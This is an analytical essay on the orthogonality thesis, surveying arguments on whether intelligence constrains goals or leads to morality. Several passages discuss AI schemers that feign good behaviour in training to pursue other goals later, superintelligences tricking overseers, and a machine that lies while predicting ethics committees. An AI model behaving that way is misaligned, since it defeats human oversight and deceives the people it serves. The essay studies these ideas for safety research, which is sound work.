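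Armstrong first argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with limitless resources and some goal G, that is given the task of designing an AI that could run on real hardware and would pursue G. If the agent would succeed, the AI it designed is physically possible, even though the agent itself is not. Armstrong adds that a rich and highly motivated human society could be an efficient agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks no such agent can exist must think that this society would fail to achieve G however hard it tried. That seems to him to contradict everything we know about human nature. This argument supports the weak form of the thesis but not the strong one, because the best real-world agent for G might still be less capable than the best agent for some other goal.

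In the second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could give it a very wide range of goals. They could presumably give it any goal a human has ever had, including those of saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, if necessary by copying a human brain. They could then make these goals more extreme, for example by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They might even edit a goal directly. Armstrong imagines a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people he never meets, and suggests replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe".

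Another of Armstrong's methods uses the fact that people's instrumental goals vary more than their final ones. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong proposes putting the gunman and the hostage inside one AI. The gunman can be a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system if there isn't enough. The hostage can be any human-level AI that wants above all to survive. One objection is that the hostage's final goal is still to survive, so a clever one would try to disable the gunman. Armstrong thinks that a hostage resembling a human would soon adopt G as its own goal, as people with Stockholm syndrome do, and that the gunman would then be unnecessary.

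Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, which concerns superintelligence. The process that produces a superintelligence, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself or a committee of AIs designing a better one, might not be able to reach every goal. He finds it plausible that some kinds of goal would be out of reach, but very unlikely that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. For that to happen, designers who wanted some other goal would have to fail every time, even though they would try to prevent it if they suspected it was coming. He also asks why failure should narrow the range of goals, since one would expect accidents and bugs to widen it. He quotes an online commenter who doubted that a computer would start feeding the hungry just because it got better at chess.

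His best argument at this stage involves an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If an Oracle were connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the human-level AI could ask what each of its possible actions would lead to, and then take the one that best serves G. In the steelworks example, the Oracle would fill in the table and the human-level AI would pick a row. Together they would make a superintelligence with goal G, so if no such superintelligence can be built, neither can an Oracle.

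The argument depends on the Oracle giving accurate answers to whoever asks. Someone who believes that every superintelligence would become moral could expect the Oracle to refuse or lie if the questioner's plans were vicious. Armstrong's other proposals partly address this objection. One is to have a committee of human-level AIs devoted to the goal G supervise the superintelligence, though he admits this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee. Another is to promise a benevolent AI something wonderful tomorrow if it pursues G today, switch it off tonight, and repeat the next day with a fresh copy.

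Armstrong then lists what someone who denies the thesis must accept:

- For some goal G, a being that has G and can build superintelligences can never build one that shares G, even though such a superintelligence could exist.
- G cannot arise by accident either.
- Nobody can build an Oracle or a general-purpose planner, or redirect a superintelligence's planning ability to new ends.
- A superintelligence will always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
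- We can create a program that will do certain things if we leave it running afterwards, but not one that will do the same things if we are going to switch it off.
- Every AI will come to care about things in the real world for their own sake.
- No trick that anyone could devise will constrain a superintelligence's goals.

The list is less damaging than it looks because some of its items are not absurd. For example, many people who accept the thesis also think that a superintelligence could trick any overseer, which is one reason they worry about it. But anyone who denies the thesis has to accept every item, and those about Oracles and planners are hard to believe for someone who thinks of prediction as a general skill.

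Armstrong claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of agents that we could build, not that he has proved the thesis for them. He expects real designers to aim for a small range of goals, and they may or may not succeed. He doesn't estimate how often they will fail, so the paper doesn't support the probability claim.

### The space of possible minds

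Yudkowsky's simplest argument appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds. A claim that none of them has a certain property is false if even one does, so it has that many chances to be false. It would therefore be rash to insist that no possible highly intelligent mind wants paperclips.

The argument from the size of the space of possible minds is not specific to goals. It would equally support the existence of minds with circular preferences, which prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. A commenter compared it to claiming that some whole number must have two prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. There are infinitely many, but a theorem shows that none of them has two, and for all we know a theorem about intelligence rules out some goals. Yudkowsky concedes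 that for someone who doubts the thesis, the size of the space supports at most an "ultraweak" version. He thinks the argument is still useful against the habit of asking what "AI" will want, as though it were a single new species.

Even if the argument establishes that a certain mind is possible, it doesn't show how often such minds will occur. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, its author gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet legs are quite easy to select for, so someone who knew only these proportions would wrongly expect intelligent animals to be legless.

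### The dispute over counting

Some people have nevertheless tried to predict what goals an AI will have from the number of possible goals. The best-known attempt concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals once it is free to. Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument in a long report. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

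Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay on the AI Optimists blog. They constructed a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Their example was a network that other researchers had trained on 992 problems to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10 to the power of 430 million ways to assign a sum to every pair. Of the assignments that get the 992 training problems right, the share that also get most of the others right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. By this counting argument, the network should have failed on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

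Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples, and obtained some that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which says we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. If we choose the chord's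 two endpoints at random, the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle is one third. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is one half. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is one quarter. The probability is undefined until we say how we choose the chord, and the same is true of probabilities for a "random" goal.

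Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he put more trust in a looser version of the argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training will avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that one could have said the same about overfitting. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rebutting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify that estimate, but they also offer some evidence against scheming, for instance that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape.

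The main reply is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. They counted input-output functions, but training selects among programs or settings of a network, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose programs are 20 bits long. If a general rule for addition takes up 4 bits, the other 16 can be anything, so 65,536 programs follow the rule. If storing the training answers one by one takes 15 bits, only 5 are left over, so only 32 programs memorise the answers, whatever they do on new problems. By this count, programs that generalise far outnumber programs that memorise, so the parody fails.

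Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A program that specifies helpfulness as its goal needs some bits to do so. A program that takes its goal from whatever is in a certain part of memory can be shorter, and nearly all the goals it might pick up would be bad. Selecting for high reward in training would not weed them out, because a schemer with any of these goals would give the right answers. Byrnes assumed an AI already capable of long-term deception. He granted that if scheming is not a realistic option for some other reason, counting provides negligible evidence of doom. He also granted that deception takes extra computation, since the schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, though he thought this might matter very little.

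Another commenter asked what counting possible goals contributes once we weight them by how likely training is to produce them. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though nearly every possible value is wrong. Defenders answered that, under every reasonable weighting they could think of, most of the weight still falls on goals that differ from ours. This may be true, but it is a claim about what training favours, which the number of possible goals cannot settle. The 2026 post argues that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the thing counted is from how developers actually train these systems.

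In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how much of the space of possible network settings produces nearly the same behaviour as a given trained network. They found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. This fits what they call the volume hypothesis, that training tends to find simple, general solutions mainly because they take up more of the space. They think the strongest version, in which only a solution's volume and its training performance matter, is probably false for real networks.

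Their comparison was between good and bad generalisation, so it leaves open whether schemers or honest systems occupy more of the space of possible networks. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that random settings would produce nearly the same behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, yet training found that behaviour. A friendly AI or a paperclip maximizer could be just as rare among all possible networks without being hard to train.

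## Would a superintelligence discover morality and act on it?

Even if developers give a machine a terrible goal, one might expect the machine to abandon it. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, a superintelligence might discover them as it would discover new theorems, and conclude that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a looser version of this idea as an unspoken assumption about AI systems in general, that better performance will make them safer.

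The full argument runs as follows:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
3. Any agent that learned them would be moved to act on them, strongly enough to overcome its other motives.
4. So a superintelligence would act morally, whatever goal it started with.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the first three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but admits that, if true, it would undermine part of his own case. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximizer, and that its real goal must have been something like making paperclips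 until it found something worthier to do. He concedes that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which the Tall Order denies.

Armstrong suggested picturing the disagreement by tracking a machine's final goal as the machine reflects and changes, and marking where the goal settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only on what morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might also be a few dozen places where it could settle, some good for us and some dreadful, in which case developers would need to start the machine close to a good one.

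### Finding the moral facts

Moral realism is a respectable position. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted it or leaned towards it. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Bentham's Bulldog, the pseudonymous blogger who wrote *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, thinks moral realism is 85% likely to be true.

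He then tries to shrink the remaining 15% with a wager. If realism is false, he says, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by assuming it is true. He gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being right, which leaves a 7.5% chance that realism is false and the wager fails. But the wager can affect only what we have reason to worry about. If there are no moral truths, a machine will not find any, however we bet. Häggström points out that intelligence also involves avoiding false beliefs. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese and, if moral realism is false, less likely to believe in objective right and wrong.

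Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if moral truths do exist, a superintelligence would find them, because it would have to find other truths of a similar kind. A machine capable of taking over the world would presumably know calculus and know that there can be no married bachelors, which it couldn't learn by observation alone. He sees no reason why its reasoning should fail on moral questions. Similarly, we wouldn't expect a good general reasoner to reject evolution while reasoning perfectly about everything else, even though we can imagine such a genius.

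The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because a machine's false beliefs about calculus would make its bridges fall down, while a false belief about the value of pleasure need not cause any such failure. One commenter on the post compared possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many clusters, each a consistent set of ideas. In this picture, reasoning takes a thinker along a strand to a nearby cluster, but nothing marks the true one, so from most starting points a thinker might never reach it. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can help us grasp new truths as well as tidy up the beliefs we already have. Neither had a way to test this, and the continuing disagreement among clever moral philosophers fits the commenter's view at least as well as Bentham's Bulldog's.

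*A testable approach to AI value alignment*, another forum post, imagines a superintelligence built in the 1800s that permits slavery because its makers aligned it with the values of their time. If we call this a failure, we seem to think the machine could have discovered something its makers had missed. The post argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule out convergence when a goal describes a discoverable property. This is correct, but only for machines that already have such a goal. A machine built to do whatever is right might turn against slavery as it learned more, whereas a machine built to enforce the property law of 1820 could learn the same facts and keep returning runaways to their owners.

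Realism would be of limited help even to a developer who wanted to build the first sort of machine. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and that nobody has explained how we would know that a machine had tracked those facts rather than merely the habits of the people it learned from. Under realism, the developer would have to estimate values instead of writing them down, and the estimate might still be badly wrong.

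Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept all of this, and Bostrom had already allowed for a morally well-informed superintelligence in 2003. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places him closer to Hume than to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that moral insight might grow out of the capacity for instrumental reasoning. But a machine could have that insight and still not be motivated to act on it.

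### From knowing to caring

Suppose that morality turned out to consist of the Ten Commandments. Häggström imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to win games of Go, and which could win more of them if humans were out of the way. It could easily work out that killing everyone would break more commandments than leaving them alone, but he expects that it would see no reason to act on that conclusion.

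Moral internalism is a family of views that connect moral judgement with motivation. On the ordinary version, a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it, just by making that judgement. If a man said he ought to give blood but felt no inclination to do so even when it was easy, we might doubt that he meant it. On a much stronger version, any mind that understands a moral truth must be motivated by it. Yudkowsky could find no standard name for this version in the literature, so he calls it "universalist moral internalism" in the Arbital article.

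Only the universalist version of internalism contradicts the orthogonality thesis. The ordinary version is a view about what counts as making a moral judgement, and Dung shows that it implies little about behaviour. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but are unmoved by it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists allow that such a professor could exist, but say that when he calls something wrong he isn't sincerely judging it wrong, perhaps because he only means that other people call it "wrong". They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong while turning everyone into paperclips. They could deny that it was making a genuine moral judgement, but Dung observes that this is not comforting, since they would have no grounds for saying that the machine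 was impossible.

Many internalists hold the still weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, or who are rational in practical matters, and that other desires may outweigh this motivation. A machine might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than any moral motivation it had.

In the survey Dung cites, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved at all. At most 41% therefore favoured both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably much lower. The survey asked about internalism in general, and the universalist version presumably has fewer supporters. A survey cannot establish who is right, but this one does show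 that a philosopher can be a realist without accepting the argument against orthogonality.

Some recent writers don't address whether an AI that knew what was right would be motivated to do it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real as mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about values. It calls this "natural alignment" and claims that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values even if its designers wanted something else. Yet the paper also says that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. If a human moral agent can know what is right and do something else, a machine might be able to as well, unless "genuine moral agent" already means one that does what is right.

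### A machine that predicts every moral judgement

Suppose a paperclip maximizer wants the steel in a hospital's beds. It can predict exactly what the hospital's ethics committee would say about taking them, knows which arguments would persuade each member, and could write a better essay on patients' rights than any of them. It uses this knowledge to decide what to say and when to lie, and it still takes the beds.

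Someone who believes that moral truth must move any mind that understands it has to say something about this machine. Yudkowsky lists six options:

1. There is a hidden flaw in the reasoning that led us to think such a machine is possible.
2. The machine is not truly intelligent, even if it can build Dyson spheres, which are vast structures that surround a star to collect its energy.
3. It does not truly understand what is right, even though its predictions never suffer and its mind needs no special twist to stop it from being moved.
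4. The orthogonality thesis is false, and such a machine must be defective in some way that makes it less capable in practice.
5. Nothing is right or wrong, because a true moral argument would have to compel everyone and no moral argument compels a paperclip maximizer.
6. Moral truth does not move every mind that understands it.

Yudkowsky thinks the nihilist option undermines itself. The paperclip maximizer doesn't worry about whether its goal could compel everyone, so it is odd for us to abandon our values because they can't.

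The machine may not fully understand what "wrong" means, just as a person blind from birth might learn everything about how sighted people use the word "red" and still lack something. But if this lack never leads to a wrong prediction or a failed plan, intelligence alone won't correct it, and the machine will do the same harm. The claim that the machine must be defective is more useful, because it could turn out to be true. A critic who could identify a task that a machine indifferent to morality would do badly, and explain how its indifference caused the failure, would have evidence against at least the strong form of the thesis.

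One could also rule the machine out by definition, by reserving the word "intelligent" for agents with reasonable ends. Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, suggested that "efficiency" would be a better word for what he meant because it has fewer connotations, but he kept "intelligence" only because it was so well established. Changing the label would still leave the hospital without its beds. The new definition would guarantee that every superintelligence is good, but that guarantee would be useless to developers, who couldn't tell whether they had built a superintelligence until they found out whether its aims were good.

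### Two doubters who stop short of denial

Bentham's Bulldog puts his credence in the thesis near 50% and doesn't claim to have refuted it. He expects that an agent with a powerful built-in urge to make paperclips would see that pleasure was more worth bringing about once it had experienced pleasure. He says that people overcome instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them, and that a machine could do the same. He thinks a machine that wasn't conscious might try to become so, just as we would want to try something called "shmeasure" if crowds of aliens told us it was the best thing there is.

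We would try shmeasure because we are curious and want our lives to go well. A paperclip maximizer would try it only if it expected more paperclips to result. Here, as with Parfit's man who ignored Tuesdays, Bentham's Bulldog relies on the idea that a fully rational agent would respond to what is objectively worth pursuing. A commenter called this circular because the dispute is over whether great intelligence brings that kind of rationality. Another said that a follower of Parfit should accept the orthogonality thesis, because an agent could reason flawlessly and still want something crazy.

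A credence of 50% still leaves reason to worry about AI. Häggström argues that anyone unsure about the Tall Order should lower their estimate of the risk from AI, though not to zero. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if intelligence doesn't bring good aims with it and zero if it does. If she considers the two possibilities equally likely, her overall estimate is 5%. Bentham's Bulldog himself gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

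Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, also partly doubts the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and literature and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much. He rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis and believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

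Aaronson's reason is that he regards education as a means of moral improvement. The world would have been better if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons, but Aaronson thinks that knowledge has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening our sympathies and helping to end slavery. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, he argues, we should want anyone who doesn't share our values to stay ignorant. He also treats the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. The more moral side won, partly, he thinks, because it attracted the cleverer and more thoughtful people. Heisenberg was an exception, but in Aaronson's view most of the academics who became Nazis were mediocrities.

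Dung agrees that history arguably supports some connection between intelligence and moral competence. But the war is a poor test of it. Many of the scientists Aaronson lists, such as Leo Szilard and Lise Meitner, were of Jewish descent and could not safely have stayed in Germany. The Allies' advantage in physics therefore reflects Nazi persecution as well as clever people's opinions of the Nazis. Education is better evidence, but it works on pupils who can already feel sympathy and shame, and mostly want others to think well of them. Teaching such a pupil how slaves lived may well change what he wants, while the same lesson might only give a paperclip maximizer useful information about labour costs, without changing its goal.

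Aaronson anticipates the complaint that he is relying on human examples, and answers by asking what ChatGPT's goal is. One could say it is to be helpful, to predict the next word, both, or neither. Future AI systems might also have partial or changeable goals, and he is "just enough of a moral realist" to think that the pursuit of wisdom, if it were one of them, would rule out the paperclip catastrophe. This is hopeful, but it depends on an AI that already values wisdom. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and ought to update. He was about to debate orthogonality with Soares.

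The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more specific reason to expect the connection. Citing evidence that includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, he suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung notes that this is technically consistent with the orthogonality thesis but would make a cruel superintelligence unlikely. He replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, and allows intelligence to include great skill at moral reasoning. This reply works if Railton's sensitivity is only a skill. If it also includes caring, as it usually does in people, Dung needs some evidence that machines can have the skill without the caring.

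Dung also notes that people often reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives that we don't revise, such as those for food and oxygen. A hunger striker overrides his drive to eat, but he is still hungry. It is less clear that everything else we care about is only a means to satisfying such drives. Dung also suggests, more safely, that because humans and AI systems are very different, the thesis might be true of AI even if it is false of us.

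### Petersen's argument from coherence

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) tries to show how a machine could come to be moral, starting from premises that Bostrom accepts. He first points out that it is hard to define a paperclip. The definition would have to settle whether staples count, or a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap at once. If a paperclip must have a real chance of holding paper together, a machine that destroyed all the paper and everyone who used it would be failing at its task. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

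People seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has improved. Yet it looks impossible for an agent to learn that one final goal is better than another. The agent would need a standard, and that standard would then seem to be its real final goal. Without one, it would just be swapping goals at random. Petersen's answer is that the agent can use coherence as its standard, looking for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. He argues that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal itself.

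Coherence alone wouldn't make the machine good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximize suffering. But he thinks a superintelligence would also have unusual beliefs about persons. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and hires thugs to drag her Tuesday self to the surgeon. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with a strange preference. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so an AI would find no sharp distinction between its future self and a descendant that shared its goal.

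Petersen then extends this reasoning backwards. The machine's designers handed their purposes on to it, just as it will hand its purposes on to its successors. To learn what its goal really is, it would consider why they wanted paperclips and see that they wanted useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, the machine would notice that other people had shaped her purposes too. Because there is no clear place to stop tracing these influences, it would look for the goal that fitted best with everyone's goals. Petersen thinks such reasoning plausibly just is ethics.

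The step from the machine's goal back to its designers' intentions is the hardest to accept. A daughter may understand why her parents wanted her to take over the shop and still become a dentist. The machine would treat its designers' intentions as a guide to its own goal only if someone had built it to try to find out what they meant. Bostrom's proposal for a machine that learns its values includes a criterion for judging which values are right, but Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify it. If designers did specify it, the machine would follow their intentions because of how they built it rather than because of its intelligence.

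Petersen gives his conclusion a probability of about 30%, since it requires several plausible claims to all be true. He also allows for an exception, because programmers might define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, with a tolerance for each. If a goal that simple were enough to get a superintelligence going, "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument therefore gives reason to doubt the probability claim but does not refute the weak form of the thesis.

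### Häggström's four challenges

*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) also discusses the vagueness of goals, as part of a wider search for weaknesses in the combination of the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The four challenges it considers include moral realism and self-reference. Self-reference is the problem that led Armstrong to exclude goals about the agent's own intelligence.

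He takes a third challenge from the physicist Max Tegmark, who asked what our goals mean in a world made of elementary particles. Suppose programmers tell a machine to save as many souls as possible, and it learns enough physics to conclude that no arrangement of particles is a soul. Its goal would then give it no guidance, and it isn't obvious what it would do. Goals that refer to "human" or "happiness" might fail in a similar way. If so, greater knowledge could undermine a final goal even if the machine discovered no moral truths, but that gives no reason to think it would adopt a kinder one.

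The fourth is that human motives are messy. Humans are the most intelligent agents we know, and we don't seem to have a fixed list of final goals from which we derive everything else. This counts against assuming that any intelligent agent must have one, though a machine with a fixed goal might still be possible. In his 2021 paper, Häggström suggests that our flexibility about goals may be a sign of confusion about what we want, and that a machine without this confusion would not be flexible in the same way.

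Häggström judged these criticisms "far from conclusive". He thought they justified some caution about predictions based on the two theses, but he considered the theses the only available framework for predicting what a superintelligent AI would want.

### A true morality might not spare us

Even if the whole argument from moral realism succeeded, humans might not benefit. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes a superintelligence that acts on a moral framework so advanced that its judgements are alien or even incomprehensible to most people. No upbringing would give a human the machine's moral abilities, so the usual relativist reason for not faulting other people's moral verdicts, that we would probably share them if we had grown up in their culture, doesn't apply. We might be unable to tell whether such a machine had discovered a difficult truth or just had bad goals.

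Bostrom describes one way that a superintelligence acting on the true morality could go badly for us. If the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence that followed it would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us all and turn our matter into hedonium.

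Bentham's Bulldog accepts this. He says that if killing us is objectively good, then we should die, and it would be wrong to worry about it. Dung adds that we probably ought not to resist. But neither view reassures someone who hoped that, if moral realism is true, a superintelligence would leave people alive.

Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we would let almost all of the accessible universe become hedonium but keep a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies would remain for maximizing pleasure. Häggström points out that we would face this choice only if the Tall Order were false and we could give the machine whatever values we liked. If the Tall Order were true, the machine would do what morality required, and we would keep our galaxy only if morality allowed it.

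## Do learning and selection tie goals to intelligence?

People who doubt that intelligence leads to morality may still think that it affects what an agent wants. Several critics grant the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, so they accept that a highly intelligent agent could want only paperclips. But they doubt that goals and intelligence vary independently in minds that developers train, that evolution shapes, or that have to compete with other minds.

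### Goals in a changing vocabulary

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, calls her alternative the obliqueness thesis. She denies both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that agents' final goals converge on a single point as their intelligence increases. In her view, an agent's goals tend to change as it gets smarter, but different agents need not end up with the same goals.

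Her argument from concepts has four steps:

1. An agent's goal refers to things the agent believes exist. An ontology is an inventory of such things.
2. As the agent becomes more intelligent, it replaces its ontology with a more accurate one.
3. It then has to translate its goal into the new terms, and there may be no translation that preserves everything.
4. So what the agent pursues depends partly on how much it has learned.

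Suppose eighteenth-century chemists had built a machine to maximize the amount of phlogiston in the world, which they believed was a substance that wood gives off when it burns. The machine learns modern chemistry and finds that phlogiston doesn't exist. It could plant forests, because the chemists thought unburnt wood was full of phlogiston. It could smelt ore, because they thought metal contained phlogiston that ore lacked. Or it could strip the oxygen from the atmosphere, killing everyone, because they thought air in which nothing would burn was saturated with phlogiston. The machine can't determine from modern chemistry which of these its goal requires.

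Translation is easy when a new theory only adds detail to an old one, but Taylor points out that physics has not developed that way. The machine could look for the translation that distorts its old goal least, but it would have to choose a measure of distortion, and she thinks that choice is more like a preference than something reasoning can settle. She also suspects that paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence. A mouse has no concept of a paperclip, and a mind that thought in terms of fundamental physics might find the concept awkward.

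In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that physics students don't change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing one's belief in God can change one's goals a great deal. Whether learning changes a goal seems to depend on how much the goal relies on a concept that the agent gives up. A goal about bent wire is safer than one about phlogiston, since no discovery in physics is likely to show that wire doesn't exist.

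Taylor also argues that a difference in beliefs can be offset by a difference in values. Anna thinks that rain and sunshine are equally likely. She scores taking an umbrella at 8 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home at 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking it has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it 5, so she takes it. Ben thinks that rain is twice as likely as sunshine but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. His scores are 4 and 4 for taking an umbrella, and 0 and 10 for leaving it. The expected utilities are 4 and about 3.3, so he takes his too. Ben's totals will always be two thirds of Anna's, so they will make the same choices, and nobody could tell from their behaviour that their beliefs and values differ.

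Taylor argues that if behaviour doesn't separate beliefs from values, then values are probably not independent of intelligence either, since nobody thinks an agent's beliefs are. She doesn't consider this her strongest argument, and a programmer who had written the probabilities and the scores into separate files would know which was which. But the argument does apply to Yudkowsky's story about the alien who pays for paperclips. The story replaces a strange desire with a strange belief about payment, and people would revise that belief as they got smarter.

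Her model of a mind that doesn't divide neatly is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and these resemble values in that no proof can settle them. Yet the algorithm keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit its other probabilities, so they don't stay fixed as a final goal is supposed to.

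Obliqueness is compatible with the weak form, since an agent could still have a goal that fits an accurate picture of the world. It threatens the strong form because Yudkowsky counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve a goal, and translating the goal is extra work. But to refute the strong form, Taylor would have to show that some goals are harder to translate than others, and she gives no reason to think that paperclips are harder to translate than human welfare. She also thinks it is probably impossible to align a superintelligence with the values humans have now, so her view doesn't make the probability claim less worrying. Asked how oblique the relation is, she guessed that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, though she wasn't sure what the number measured, and a commenter guessed 60 degrees.

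### The price of generality

*Orthogonality is Expensive* starts from how engineers build AI systems. A fully general planner, like the machine in the steelworks, has a separate goal that someone can replace without changing the rest of the planner.

Many trained systems have no such division. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns what to do in each situation, without building a separate model of the world. This saves a lot of computation when the system chooses an action. A planner that considers ten actions at each of six steps has to compare a million sequences, while the trained system picks an action in one pass because most of the computation happened during training. But it may do very badly if someone changes the reward.

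On this view, a planner that can serve any goal gives up efficiency for generality, and most practical systems will be less general. This is a good objection to the picture of intelligence as an engine to which one can attach any goal, but it is a weaker objection to the strong form of the thesis. A developer could train a system to make paperclips from the start, and tying its skills to that goal would be just as efficient. The extra resources are needed to make the goal changeable later.

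The cost argument could matter more for the probability claim. One commenter on the post suggested that a system might have to give up its initial goal to become much more intelligent, or that only systems with certain goals would manage it. If developers deleted misbehaving systems while they were still too simple to deceive anyone, the remaining ones might be friendly. Another commenter answered that goals compatible with human life are such a small share of all possible goals that almost any small change would miss them. Neither offered evidence about which changes training favours.

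### Values that decide what to notice

Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), argues that evolved intelligence included values from the beginning. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes, for example, will spit out a poisonous berry. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls this mechanism a vicarious selector, because it rejects harmful behavior that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Humans have many such selectors, from pain and hunger to feelings and social norms. They work in different situations and often conflict, and Heylighen thinks no single utility function could replace them.

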